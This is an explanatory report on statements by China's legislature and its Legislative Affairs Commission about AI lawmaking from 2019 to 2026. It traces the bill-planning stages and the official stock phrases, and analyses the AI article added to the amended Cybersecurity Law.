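# Statements by China's National People's Congress and its Legislative Affairs Commission on AI legislation

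## Who speaks for China's legislature and how a bill reaches its agenda

Since 2019, officials of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature, have repeatedly told the press that it is studying laws on artificial intelligence. As of 4 November 2026, China had no unified national statute on AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* ("China will speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation", 2026). Two days later, the legislature closed a session at which it ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization and adopted several laws, none of them on AI, according to *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) by the state news agency Xinhua.

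The significance of a promise to study a law depends on who makes it and how far the bill has advanced through a fairly fixed sequence of plans and readings.

### The Standing Committee and its staff

The full NPC meets once a year, for about a week in March. According to NPC Observer (2023), a specialist site that follows the legislature, the NPC had passed legislation at every annual session since 2015. The full NPC mostly passes laws of fundamental importance or revisions of statutes it enacted itself. Other bills go to the NPC Standing Committee, a smaller body that meets through the rest of the year under its chairman, Zhao Leji. The committee's leadership group, the Council of Chairpersons, calls the committee's sessions and approves its annual legislative plan.

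The Legislative Affairs Commission is the Standing Committee's professional staff. Its employees work full-time, outnumber the Standing Committee's members and include more legal experts than the staff of any other NPC body, according to NPC Observer's *"Invisible Legislators" at the Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National Legislature*. They draft the legislative plans, write some bills, propose amendments to others and check drafts against the constitution. But the Commission has no power to legislate and works through the Council of Chairpersons, the NPC's special committees or the legislature itself. A Commission spokesperson who talks about AI legislation therefore represents an office that draws up the list of bills but cannot put one to a vote.

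Most bills start outside the legislature. The Standing Committee's current five-year plan, which NPC Observer (2023) translated in full, lists a lead drafter or submitting body for each bill. The State Council, China's cabinet, is listed for 48 of the 79 bills in the top class, one of them jointly with the Central Military Commission. Many of the others are assigned to NPC special committees, which each cover a field such as finance or the environment, and some to the Supreme People's Court and the State Supervision Commission, the anti-corruption body. The plan lists no drafter for AI legislation.

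NPC delegates can also propose bills, and they submitted 268 in 2025. The special committees consider these proposals and report at the end of the year on what should happen to them. Delegates regularly propose an AI law, but the committees' 2025 reports contained no meaningful update on it, according to Changhao in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, a newsletter from NPC Observer. Press reports that delegates have "proposed an AI law" are therefore weak evidence that one is coming.

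### Two kinds of spokesperson

The NPC session spokesperson serves for one annual session and briefs the press the day before it opens. Recent spokespeople have come more from diplomacy and government than from legislative drafting. Zhang Yesui, a veteran diplomat, made his debut in March 2018 (CGTN, *Veteran diplomat Zhang Yesui makes debut at China's top legislature press conference*) and spoke again in 2019. Wang Chao, the spokesperson in 2023, was the ninth person in the role and had been a vice-minister of both commerce and foreign affairs, according to Cao (2023), *China calls its sanctions law 'necessary'*. Lou Qinjian was the spokesperson in 2025 and again in 2026, when he briefed the press on 4 March (China Daily, 2026, *China's national legislature holds news conference ahead of annual session*).

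Questions at these briefings range widely. Zhu and Xu's *First Briefing From National People's Congress Spotlights China's Economic, AI Strengths* reports that in 2025 Lou took questions on economic prospects, local government debt, the AI company DeepSeek and a law for private business. He spoke about two months before the Standing Committee published its plan for the year, so his answers can suggest what the plan would include but can't confirm it.

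The Legislative Affairs Commission has its own spokespersons, who speak far more often. The Commission set up the spokespersons' office in mid-2019, with the approval of the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department, and held its first press conference on 21 August that year. The first two spokespersons were Zang Tiewei, director of its research department, and Yue Zhongming, director of its legislative planning department, according to Cao's *Legislative Affairs Commission spokespersons appointed* (2019). The role goes with those two jobs, so the spokespersons change as officials move on. Zang was still speaking for the Commission in December 2022, when CGTN's *China to further enhance legislative institutions and mechanisms* (2022) quoted him. SESEC (2023), a European standards project in China, reported that Yang Heqing presented the five-year plan in October 2023. Wang Xiang gave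 a briefing in December 2024, and Huang Haihua gave one in April 2025.

These briefings usually come a few days before a regular Standing Committee session and follow a set format. The spokesperson previews the bills, reports how many public comments earlier drafts received, and takes questions. NPC Observer, a well-placed outside observer, infers that the questions are "mostly pre-arranged, it appears". The first press conference was looser. Zang answered Reuters on same-sex marriage and the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao on Hong Kong, and ignored a question from the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily about a property tax law, according to NPC Observer's *At First Press Conference, NPCSC Legislative Commission Reports on Public Comments* (2019). Between October 2019 and July 2025, no overseas outlet asked a question. If the questions are mostly pre-arranged, an answer about AI at such a briefing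 is closer to an announcement than to an off-the-cuff reply.

### From a plan to a vote

Each Standing Committee since 1993 has adopted a five-year legislative plan, which needs the approval of the Party's central leadership. The current one dates from 7 September 2023, runs to 2028 and has three classes:

- Category I has 79 bills for which conditions are "relatively ripe" and which the Standing Committee plans to take up during its term.
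- Category II has 51 bills to work on without delay and submit once conditions are ripe.
- Category III has about a dozen broad areas, among them data ownership and climate change, that need more research before anyone can say what law is necessary or feasible.

AI appears in a paragraph at the end of Category I, rather than in any of the numbered lists. The paragraph names "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" as one of several Party priorities on which the Standing Committee may schedule bills "at the appropriate time". NPC Observer read this as giving an AI bill the same priority as the numbered Category I bills, though one was not certain to appear. The previous two legislatures reviewed only about 75% of their Category I projects and 25% of those in Category II, and did not pass every bill they reviewed. Zhao Leji has called the plan "aspirational and guiding in nature".

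The annual plan is a better guide to timing. The Council of Chairpersons approves it in principle in December and finalises it in April, and it is published in May. The State Council issues a separate plan. The Standing Committee's plan sorts bills into those continuing under review, those due for an initial review that year, and preparatory projects. For preparatory projects, the bodies concerned are to press on with research and drafting, and the Standing Committee will arrange a review "as circumstances allow" (视情安排审议). NPC Observer (2024) calls these "backup projects" that will most likely become law eventually but are unlikely to be reviewed that year.

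The NPC Standing Committee's annual legislative plans for 2024 and 2026, *全国人大常委会２０２４年度立法工作计划* (2024) and *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), both put AI in the preparatory group. Of the 22 bills that the 2024 plan named as preparatory projects, nine had moved up to initial or continued review by 2026, and one of those nine, the Law on National Development Plans, had already passed. Eight were still preparatory projects, including a telecommunications law and a revision of the railway law. A preparatory project can also be reviewed sooner than the plan indicates. The revision of the Lawyers Law was one of those eight, but Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that the Standing Committee reviewed a draft in August 2026.

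Listing a bill for initial review is a firmer commitment, but these bills can also be delayed. The revision of the law on bidding for public contracts was due for initial review in 2024, and the 2026 plan lists it for initial review again.

Once a bill reaches the Standing Committee, it usually goes through three reviews, or readings, at separate sessions. The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee deliberates on the text, and the Commission proposes changes. A vote normally follows the third reading, and the president then signs an order promulgating the law. Some bills move faster. The law against cross-border corruption, on the initial-review list for 2026, had its first reading on 25 August and passed at the next session, on 6 November. Others stall at a late stage. The Financial Stability Law had been through two readings by spring 2025, and Changhao (2025), in *Chinese Legislature's Preliminary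 Agenda for 2025*, considered it almost certain to pass that year. It was still pending when the Standing Committee finalised its 2026 plan. Until 2023, a bill expired if the legislature took no action on it for two years after a reading, but the leadership can now keep such a bill under consideration.

### What the stock phrases commit the legislature to

Officials use a few stock phrases to describe a bill's progress, and most correspond roughly to a stage on this route. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

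| Wording | Usual place | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| "Strengthen research" on legislation | Standing Committee's March work report; replies to delegates | Study only, with no draft, drafter or date |
| Put forward proposals "at the appropriate time" | Replies to delegates | Study, often because ministries think a law premature |
| Include in a plan "when conditions are ripe" | Replies to delegates | Support in principle, with timing open |
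| Preparatory project | Annual plan | Research and drafting now; a reading only if circumstances allow |
| "Will formulate" | March work report | Intention to take up the bill this year, subject to the plan in May |
| Initial review | Annual plan | First reading expected this year, though it may slip |
| On the agenda of the coming session | Commission briefing | A reading within days |

The weaker phrases can sound more encouraging than they are. In 2025 delegates proposed a law to promote the "low-altitude economy" of drones and other low-flying aircraft. The regulators agreed "in principle" but thought the industry too young for a comprehensive statute. The special committee sided with them and added what Changhao calls the "formulaic" advice to strengthen research and make proposals at the appropriate time, a polite way of declining for now. A proposed geological survey law got a more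 favorable answer. A draft already existed, and the committee wanted the bill included in a legislative plan when conditions were ripe.

A stronger promise may still get a bill only onto the preparatory list. The NPC's agriculture committee said it would "actively push for" laws on agricultural protection and promotion to be included in the 2026 plan. The plan lists them among its preparatory projects, in the same clause as AI.

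"Will formulate" signals a much stronger commitment than "strengthen research", more so than the English suggests. In its March 2025 work report, the Standing Committee used "will formulate" for a list of named laws, but said only that the legislature would "intensify research on legislation" in emerging fields such as AI. Its 2026 report again referred to strengthening legislative research on AI, according to Global Times (2026). Even "will formulate" is not binding. Changhao (2024), in *Previewing the NPC Standing Committee's 2024 Legislative and Oversight Agenda*, warned that a few of the bills in that year's work report might end up as preparatory projects. That report listed the Social Assistance Law among the laws the legislature would formulate, but the bill became a preparatory project two months later.

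### A worked example: the Private Economy Promotion Law

The private economy law that Lou discussed in March 2025 went through nearly all of these stages quickly and in public. It was not among the 130 bills that the Standing Committee listed in its five-year plan in September 2023.

The first clear signal of the private sector promotion law came on 21 February 2024, when the Ministry of Justice, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning ministry) and the Legislative Affairs Commission held a symposium with entrepreneurs and scholars. They said that drafting had begun and would speed up, according to China Daily's *China drafts new law to help develop private sector* (2024). On 8 March the Standing Committee said in its work report that China would formulate the law, according to Xinhua's *China to formulate private sector promotion law* (2024). The annual plan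 released on 8 May listed it as the sixth bill for initial review and included AI among the preparatory projects.

The State Council then published a draft for comment from 10 October to 8 November 2024, according to the legislative history in NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Promoting the Private Economy* (2025). On 19 December Wang Xiang announced at a Commission briefing that the first reading would begin that Saturday, according to Xinhua's *Lawmakers to deliberate draft law on private sector promotion* (2024), and it began as scheduled on 21 December. On 21 February 2025 the Commission gave similar notice of the second reading, according to China Daily's *Draft law to promote private economy* (2025), and lawmakers took up the bill three days later.

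On 4 March, between the second and third readings, Lou said that the legislature was working to finalise the law as soon as possible and would next revise the draft carefully. He gave no date. Huang Haihua of the Commission was more specific on 25 April, saying that the draft was ready for its third review. Huang also called the law "a crucial decision made by the central leadership", in China Daily's *Legislative items to be unveiled, revised in 2025* (2025). Backing at that level probably explains how a bill that was not in the five-year plan could move ahead of dozens that were.

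The Standing Committee passed the law on 30 April 2025, a little over 14 months after the symposium and just over four months after the first reading. The law has 78 articles in nine chapters and took effect on 20 May, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law dedicated to promoting private sector* (2025).

The speed made the process less open. The legislature published only the first of its drafts for comment. The February draft reportedly required the State Council and local governments to report regularly to their legislatures on what they had done for private firms. As the legal scholar Horsley (2025) pointed out in *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law*, the final text dropped this requirement, and the official report on the February draft did not mention it. She found little new substance in the law and saw it mainly as a political statement of support for private business.

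## The 2019 promise of AI laws and what followed up to 2024

### The origin of "healthy development"

Chinese legislators' wording on AI law goes back to a speech that Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's general secretary, gave on 31 October 2018. Xi was chairing a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leadership body, and Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University, lectured on AI. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) introduces its English version of the official account by quoting the scholar Yiyi Lu, who says such sessions also serve to build consensus among leaders and send signals to lower officials.

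Most of the speech was about growth. Xi called AI a strategic technology, wanted China to control the core technologies itself, and listed uses from elder care to public security. Near the end, he said officials should analyse and prevent potential risks and ensure that AI was "secure, reliable, and controllable". He then called for research on legal, ethical and social issues, and for laws, institutions and ethical principles "that ensure the healthy development of AI".

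"Healthy development" (健康发展) means that AI should grow quickly, but within rules that keep it safe and under control. In Xi's sentence, the laws serve the development, so the phrase puts more emphasis on promoting AI than on restraining it. It does not specify how much restraint is needed, and an official could use it to support a law made up mostly of subsidies or mostly of prohibitions. Chinese officials also use the phrase for many other industries.

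English translations vary more than the Chinese does. On 23 October 2025 Wang Xiang, a spokesperson for the Legislative Affairs Commission, said a planned legal provision on AI would "promote the healthy development of AI" (促进人工智能健康发展), according to CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025). Reporting on the same briefing, China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025) used "healthy and orderly development", while Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) used "safe and sound development". "Sound" is another translation of 健康, and "safe" probably reflects a second Chinese phrase from the briefing, 安全与发展 ("safety and development"). A new adjective in an English report is therefore poor evidence of a new policy. The first Chinese phrase is still in use and appears in the name of the legislation now planned,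 as Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) shows.

### The legislature's own study session

The legislature responded to Xi's speech within a month. On 24 November 2018 Li Zhanshu, then chairman of the NPC Standing Committee, led a study session on AI for the Council of Chairpersons. Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision, also gave members of the Standing Committee a lecture that year on AI's development and social impact. The lecture appeared in English as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018).

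According to Xinhua's *Senior legislators discuss legislative work to foster, regulate AI development* (2018), the participants said Xi's speech had made specific demands of people's congresses. They wanted the NPC to plan its legislative and supervisory work around "leapfrog development" in key technologies such as AI. The NPC's special committees, its working bodies and the relevant departments were to research AI's legal issues "as soon as possible" and make "sound preparations" for legislation to promote "healthy and orderly development".

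The legislators used urgent language but asked only for research and preparation. Their instruction carried weight because they control the legislature's agenda, but Xinhua's account mentions no particular law, lead drafter or deadline. Just over three months later, the NPC session spokesperson, Zhang Yesui, could still report only research and preparation to the press.

### Zhang Yesui's answer on 4 March 2019

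Zhang answered a question on AI at the briefing for the 2019 session. The fullest Chinese account is a Xinhua report printed by 浙江法制报 (2019), a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province. The report summarises the answer but omits the reporter's question. CGTN's *China to legislate on personal information protection, AI* gives more of the answer, in English.

Like Xi, Zhang began with the case for AI, saying that it would lead a new round of technological and industrial change and that some countries had made it a national strategy. Zhang added that the effects of its use were still uncertain and that it could raise new problems of law, ethics and public policy. China would therefore "encourage the development of AI technology and its application" and at the same time "strengthen prevention and proper guidance to ensure it's secure and controllable".

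This is what "healthy development" means, with encouragement first and prevention second. The English versions differ in how strict the second half sounds. CGTN wrote "proper guidance", while China Daily's *Highlights of news conference of NPC session* (2019) used "restraint guidance" and described the prevention as forward-looking. It also used "safe and controllable" where CGTN had "secure and controllable". The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security, so the phrase can include accidents, crime and threats to the state.

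Zhang then turned to legislation and made two separate points, which are easy to run together:

- The Standing Committee had put several bills "closely related to AI" in its five-year plan. Zhang's examples were a data security law, a personal information protection law and a revision of the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress.
- It had listed legislation on AI itself as a project for prompt study (列入抓紧研究项目). It would investigate the legal questions in depth, with the aim of giving AI innovation "strong" legal support.

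Only the second point was about an AI law, and it promised study. English coverage made this less clear. CGTN's headline described China as legislating on AI, although the article was mainly about the related bills. China Daily's summary went further, calling AI legislation "a priority" and saying "a debate" would follow. Both words seem to be loose translations. 抓紧 means to do something promptly, and 论证 is the ordinary term for assessing whether a proposal is justified and workable. Readers who relied on the English summary would have expected a bill much sooner than the Chinese report gave them reason to.

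### What became of the laws named with AI

Zhang also spoke about many other bills that day, so it is possible to check how well his wording predicted what the legislature would do. Four of them are useful comparisons because, like AI, they concerned technology, data or security. The table also includes the revision of the science and technology law, which he had linked directly to AI.

| Bill | What Zhang said in March 2019 | Adopted |
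|---|---|---|
| Export Control Law | To be formulated, among the tasks for 2019 | 17 October 2020 |
| Biosecurity Law | To be formulated, among the tasks for 2019 | 17 October 2020 |
| Data Security Law | To be formulated, among the tasks for 2019; also in the five-year plan | 10 June 2021 |
| Personal Information Protection Law | In the five-year plan; drafting under way, with early passage the aim | 20 August 2021 |
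| Law on Scientific and Technological Progress (revision) | In the five-year plan | 24 December 2021 |
| Legislation on AI | Listed for prompt study | None by November 2026 |

All five of the other bills passed within three years. AI legislation was still missing more than seven years later.

Zhang had already distinguished between these laws in his Chinese wording. For export control, data security and biosecurity, he used the verb "formulate" (制定) and placed the bills among the year's tasks. The plan for 2019 was still a preliminary draft, and he said that the Standing Committee would revise it based on delegates' comments. For personal information, he said that the departments concerned were "studying and drafting" a law and would try to bring it out soon. He mentioned no draft of an AI law and did not give the future law a name.

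Zhang's reasons also differed. On personal information, he could point to the specific problem that rules were scattered across the criminal law, the consumer protection law, the Cybersecurity Law, the E-Commerce Law and others, and a dedicated statute would bring them together. On AI, he pointed to uncertainty about the technology's effects, which is a reason to study the subject but gives drafters little guidance on what a law should say.

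An English reader could easily have missed this too. Cao (2019), in *More legislative work underway*, reported that laws on export controls, data security and biosecurity were to be drafted, and that laws on personal information and AI were "being studied". This correctly separates the first group but gives personal information and AI the same status, although according to the Chinese report one of those two bills was already being drafted.

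The wording was a better guide to the order in which bills would advance than to their timing. Of the three security bills among the tasks for 2019, only two had a first reading that year, biosecurity in October and export control in December. The data security bill had its first reading in June 2020. So even a bill that Zhang said the legislature would formulate could take more than two years to pass.

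AI was the only subject that Zhang described as listed for study in this one briefing, so the comparison can't show how often such projects eventually become law. The Chinese report of March 2019 did not promise a national AI law within that legislature's term, which ended in 2023, so the failure to pass one did not break a commitment.

In a narrower sense, the legislature did what Zhang had said it would, because he had spoken of laws related to AI and all three of his examples passed. The Personal Information Protection Law directly affects AI systems. It requires companies that use personal data to make automated decisions to keep those decisions transparent and fair, and bars them from using the decisions to charge customers unreasonably different prices. The revised science and technology law added provisions on research ethics. *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI*, a 2022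 survey by the legal scholars Shen and Liu, describes a move "from soft law to hard law", though China still had no unified AI statute at the time.

This was an early sign of the legislature's later approach. It dealt with AI through laws on data, privacy and science while it continued to study whether AI needed its own law.

### Zang Tiewei and AI fraud in June 2023

Press coverage of Zang Tiewei's briefings for the Legislative Affairs Commission seems to contain only one remark by him on AI legislation, and it is general.

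Zang made the statement on 25 June 2023, at a Commission press conference, while talking about fraud. The subject was in the news. In May, police in Inner Mongolia had described a case in which a fraudster used face-swapping software on a video call to pose as a man's friend and persuaded him to transfer 4.3 million yuan (about $622,000). The English reports do not include the question Zang was answering.

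He mainly argued that existing law was enough. "Using AI to defraud is no different from traditional fraud," he said, according to China Daily's *Anti-fraud law applies to AI fraud, official says* (2023). The Criminal Law covered the fraud itself. The law against telecom and online fraud, which the Standing Committee passed in September 2022, covered people who supplied the technical means. Those suppliers would face administrative penalties, and criminal liability in serious cases.

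Global Times' *China’s legislature to enhance law enforcement against 'deepfake' scam* (2023) paraphrases Zang as then saying that the legislative bodies were "strengthening studies on legal issues related to AI to improve relevant legal systems". This is the weakest of the stock phrases on AI legislation. It is also weaker than Zhang's answer four years earlier, which had at least described AI legislation as a project. "Relevant legal systems" could equally mean an AI law or amendments to the fraud law or the Criminal Law.

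Less than three weeks before Zang's cautious remarks, the State Council had published a plan for 2023 that included preparing a draft AI law for review, as Caixin Global's *China puts drafting AI law on national legislative agenda* (2023) reported. Neither China Daily nor Global Times reported Zang mentioning the plan. His caution is consistent with it, because a bill on the cabinet's list has not yet reached the legislature, and a Commission spokesperson would have had little to announce. Still, his remarks did not support journalists who read the plan as a sign that a law was close.

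Zang's argument works well for fraud, an old offence now committed with a new tool, but less well where AI creates problems that older laws did not foresee. *Lawmakers vigilant of use of AI in fraud* (2023), a China Daily editorial on the NPC's English website, made this point four days later. It welcomed Zang's remarks as reassurance but argued that "the law must be updated". For example, it questioned how anyone could now prove who signed a contract over a video link. It also noted that the police struggle to reach fraudsters based overseas, though a new statute would do little about that.

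The editorial proposed a fairly narrow remedy. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had issued rules on "deep synthesis", the technology behind face-swapping and voice-changing. The rules require providers to label synthetic people clearly where the public might be misled. The newspaper wanted clearer penalties for providers who ignored the rules, in proportion to the harm caused. It did not ask for a comprehensive AI law, so its call for more legislation still fitted the approach of adding to existing rules one problem at a time.

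### The session briefings of 2023 and 2024

The annual session briefings used broader language. In March 2023, when Wang Chao was spokesperson, the theme was legislation in "key, emerging fields", according to Global Times' *China's national legislature focuses on key, emerging fields and foreign relations*. Officials often put AI under that heading, but the heading alone isn't evidence of an AI bill. The measures Global Times described included countermeasures against foreign sanctions and an amendment to the Legislation Law, which governs how China makes its laws.

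On 4 March 2024, at his first session as spokesperson, Lou Qinjian said that accelerating legislation in frontier fields such as AI and biotechnology would be a major task for the Standing Committee that year, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s ‘two sessions’ 2024* (2024). Future laws would aim at "stimulating technological innovation" and dealing with "ethical, moral, and safety concerns".

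Lou spoke of speeding up legislation within the year, which sounds much stronger than "strengthening studies". But the statement covered a group of fields, so work on any law touching AI or biotechnology would have satisfied it. When the Standing Committee published its plan two months later, AI was only a preparatory project.

Lou's answer says more about the kind of law the legislature had in mind. The newspaper reported it as part of a pledge to overcome American sanctions on science and technology, when the United States was restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Lou also pointed to past work on technology laws, including the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which Zhang had named in 2019. As in Xi's 2018 speech, innovation came first, and ethics and safety were among the conditions for it. Foreign pressure had, if anything, strengthened the case for a law that would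 help Chinese developers as well as regulate them.

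## The 2025 statements and the AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

### Lou Qinjian on DeepSeek

In March 2024, Lou Qinjian called faster legislation on AI a major task for the year. When he briefed the press again on 4 March 2025, he spoke about AI at some length but not about an AI law. CGTN's *NPC spokesperson explains how China ensures data privacy, security* (2025) reports that he was answering a question about worries over the use of AI and the popularity of DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up whose R1 model performed on a par with leading American systems at a fraction of the cost.

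Lou mostly talked about China's place in the world. He said DeepSeek's open-source release of its models had spread AI worldwide and contributed "Chinese wisdom" (Xinhua, 2025). He acknowledged that AI brought unpredictable risks in security, social governance and ethics. He also cited the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese proposal for international cooperation, and said China stood ready to work with all countries "to promote the healthy development of AI", as translated in *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (Cao, 2025). Xi had used the phrase in 2018 to describe the purpose of Chinese laws, but Lou used it in a diplomatic offer that required nothing of the legislature.

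Lou also said that the Standing Committee had reviewed 39 bills and adopted 24 since the previous session, and that it would keep improving the legal system. Xinhua's report, which is long but not a verbatim transcript, does not mention a domestic AI law in either answer. The only law mentioned in the discussion of AI was existing data law, which Lou said China followed in protecting privacy.

His silence would mean little on its own, because the reporter had asked about a company. But it fits with what the Standing Committee told delegates four days later.

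### "Research" in the work report

Zhao Leji presented the Standing Committee's work report on 8 March. Changhao counted 34 bills tentatively scheduled for review in 2025, none of them an AI law. The promise to intensify research on AI legislation came in a separate sentence, which also covered the digital economy, big data, autonomous driving, the low-altitude economy and aerospace. The 34 bills included a revision of the Cybersecurity Law, listed under national and public security, with no indication that it would involve AI.

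In *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025), the regulatory news service MLex saw caution about a comprehensive law at a time when industry wanted growth and China was competing with the United States. That is a fair reading of what the legislature was willing to promise. The work report mentioned AI and the digital economy in the same sentence about research, but drafting had already begun. Changhao (2025), in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2024 Legislative Proposals*, reported that an NPC committee and 18 other agencies had been working on a digital economy law since May 2024. The Ministry of Science and Technology was leading work on an AI law and had already produced a "framework draft".

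Delegates wanted different things. According to Cao, the legal scholar Ma Yide complained that China's digital laws were not systematic enough and said that data, personal information and AI "cannot be addressed in isolation". He asked for a special plan covering all digital legislation. Zhong, from the appliance maker Midea, wanted to amend existing statutes such as the Copyright Law to settle who is liable when AI-generated content infringes someone's rights.

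### Zhou Guangquan's case for waiting

Zhou Guangquan, a vice-chair of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee and dean of Tsinghua University's law school, soon addressed timing more directly. He told a forum in Beijing that the legislature recognised the need to regulate AI but saw no immediate urgency for a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (1 April 2025).

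His reasons were that the subject needed more research and that China should proceed gradually. He was also reluctant to borrow from the European Union's AI Act, which classes AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on the most dangerous uses. Some Chinese lawyers favoured a similar approach. One, whom Cao quoted during the March session, wanted legislation to sort AI applications by risk and regulate each category differently. The disagreement was therefore over the design of a law as well as its timing, and the lack of an agreed design gave the legislature a practical reason to wait.

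Zhou's position gives his remarks some weight, but he was speaking at a forum, not presenting a committee decision. His remarks were consistent with the cabinet's plans. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 plans but dropped it from the 2025 plan, according to Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025).

About half a year after Zhou's remarks, his own committee proposed an article on AI for a law that was already under revision.

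### Wang Xiang's briefing of 23 October

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, sets security duties for those who run computer networks in China. Its revision was well under way before it included AI. The Party's cyberspace office had consulted the public on drafts in September 2022 and again in spring 2025, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025). The site names the principal drafters as that office and the Legislative Affairs Commission, for which Wang Xiang briefed reporters on the bill.

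The draft given a first reading in September 2025 contained nothing on AI, as Caixin noted. According to the Constitution and Law Committee's report, which Geopolitechs translated in *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, some Standing Committee members, local authorities and members of the public wanted the law to respond to the rapid spread of AI. The Constitution and Law Committee reviewed the draft on 28 September, with officials from the cyberspace regulator present, and met again on 15 October. It then recommended adding an article on AI.

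Wang announced the addition on 23 October, the day before the second reading. He said AI was a strategic technology and its use throughout the economy would "inject new momentum into advancing Chinese-style modernization", according to China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025). But he said new technologies had also brought new cybersecurity threats, and cybercrime was frequent. The AI article was meant to balance development with security and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

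In the Chinese report by CCTV News, Wang called the AI article a "provision in principle" (原则性规定), a term for a clause that sets a direction and leaves the detail to later rules. He described the changes to legal liability elsewhere in the bill as a "small incision" (小切口), meaning a narrow amendment aimed at particular problems. Press accounts of the briefing do not report him saying that the article replaced a future AI law or prepared the way for one.

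The Standing Committee adopted the amendment on 28 October, after two readings instead of the usual three, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The first draft, which the legislature had published for comment, had no AI article. The public could therefore ask for one but never had a formal chance to comment on its wording.

### Article 20, clause by clause

The provision became Article 20 and has two paragraphs. The last row of the table covers the second.

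| What the state is to do | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Support basic theoretical research and key technologies such as algorithms | Public backing for research | How much money, and for whom |
| Advance infrastructure such as training data resources and computing power | Building data sets and computing centres | Whose data developers may use, and on what terms |
| Improve ethical norms for AI | Ethics codes and review procedures | What the norms are and whether companies must follow them |
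| Strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision | New rules and checks by regulators | Which systems, which tests and which regulator |
| Promote AI's application and healthy development | Wider use of AI, within rules | How to choose when use and safety conflict |
| Support new methods of cybersecurity management, including the use of AI | AI tools for defending networks | Who should adopt them, and when |

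Support for research and infrastructure comes first, followed by ethics and risk, the same order that Xi and Zhang Yesui had used. The final wording moved slightly further towards promotion. Under the text Wang described on 23 October, the state would "innovate and strengthen" safety supervision of AI and promote its healthy development. The adopted text, printed in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* (2026), drops "innovate" and adds "application" (应用) to the aim of healthy development, which makes the spread of AI an explicit goal of a security law.

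### What binds companies and what states policy

Every clause of Article 20 states policy. The subject of each sentence is "the state", and the article names no ministry, deadline or budget. The Chinese text reads "the state supports" (国家支持) research, without 应当 ("shall"), the word Chinese drafters commonly use to impose an obligation. Geopolitechs' English version uses "shall support", which sounds like an enforceable duty. None of the penalty articles in the amendment refers to Article 20, so a company cannot be fined for breaching it.

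The binding changes are elsewhere in the amendment, and they apply to AI companies only as they apply to other businesses:

- Operators of critical information infrastructure that neglect their security duties face fines of 2 million to 10 million yuan (about $280,000 to $1.4 million) if the consequences are particularly severe, such as the loss of a system's main functions. The managers responsible face fines of up to 1 million yuan.
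- Network operators that fail to stop the spread of prohibited information face the same maximum of 10 million yuan in the worst cases. This could affect a company that runs a public chatbot, because the duty covers online services generally.
- Anyone who sells key network equipment without the required security certification now faces a specific penalty, including confiscation of the proceeds.

Regulators had already used these general duties in a case reported by *People's Daily*. A Beijing company's app secretly uploaded data on which other apps its users had installed or removed. It also demanded unnecessary access to storage when users uploaded AI avatars. Regulators ordered the company to correct these practices and imposed a warning and a fine under the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other laws, without needing a rule specific to AI.

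Article 20 may still matter indirectly, because regulators can cite it as national law when they write more detailed rules. Lawyers at the firm Covington pointed out in Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* that the amendment contains no means of carrying out its AI policy, but they expected such rules or technical standards to follow. The AI provisions mainly declare that the state will act. After the vote, an official of the Legislative Affairs Commission said that they "actively responded to" practical needs, according to China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025).

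### A preference for amendments, or a stopgap?

Caixin read the amendment as a strategic move away from a single AI law, which had stalled, towards more flexible provisions in existing laws. The timing supports this reading. The cabinet had dropped its draft law, Zhou had said there was no hurry, and the legislature then put AI into a statute it was already amending. This method also let legislators act within weeks, without having to settle how to classify risks or who should be liable for harm.

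The way the article was added makes it less certain that it was part of a deliberate strategy. If the leadership had decided to regulate AI by amending existing laws, the drafters would probably have put AI in the bill from the start. Instead, they added it between readings in response to comments, and Wang gave no general account of how China should legislate on AI. A single addition to one bill is weak evidence of a lasting preference, although it resembles the legislature's earlier use of data and privacy laws.

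The competing interpretation is that Article 20 was a stopgap until China was ready for a fuller law. The best argument for this is that the article settles so little that it can hardly replace a separate AI law. Even Zhang Yanlai, the lawyer whom Caixin cited in favour of amendments, called them more practical because a comprehensive law was not yet ready. His reasoning supports amending existing laws now but leaves room for an AI law later.

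Statements from around the time of the vote also suggest that lawmakers saw more work ahead. Hao Ping, a member of the Standing Committee, spoke of the need for a legislative framework to make AI comply with security standards, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025). On the day the amendment passed, the Party published its recommendations for the next five-year economic plan, which called for China to "refine relevant laws, regulations, policies" on AI. Either a new statute or further amendments could do that, so the Party's wording fits both readings.

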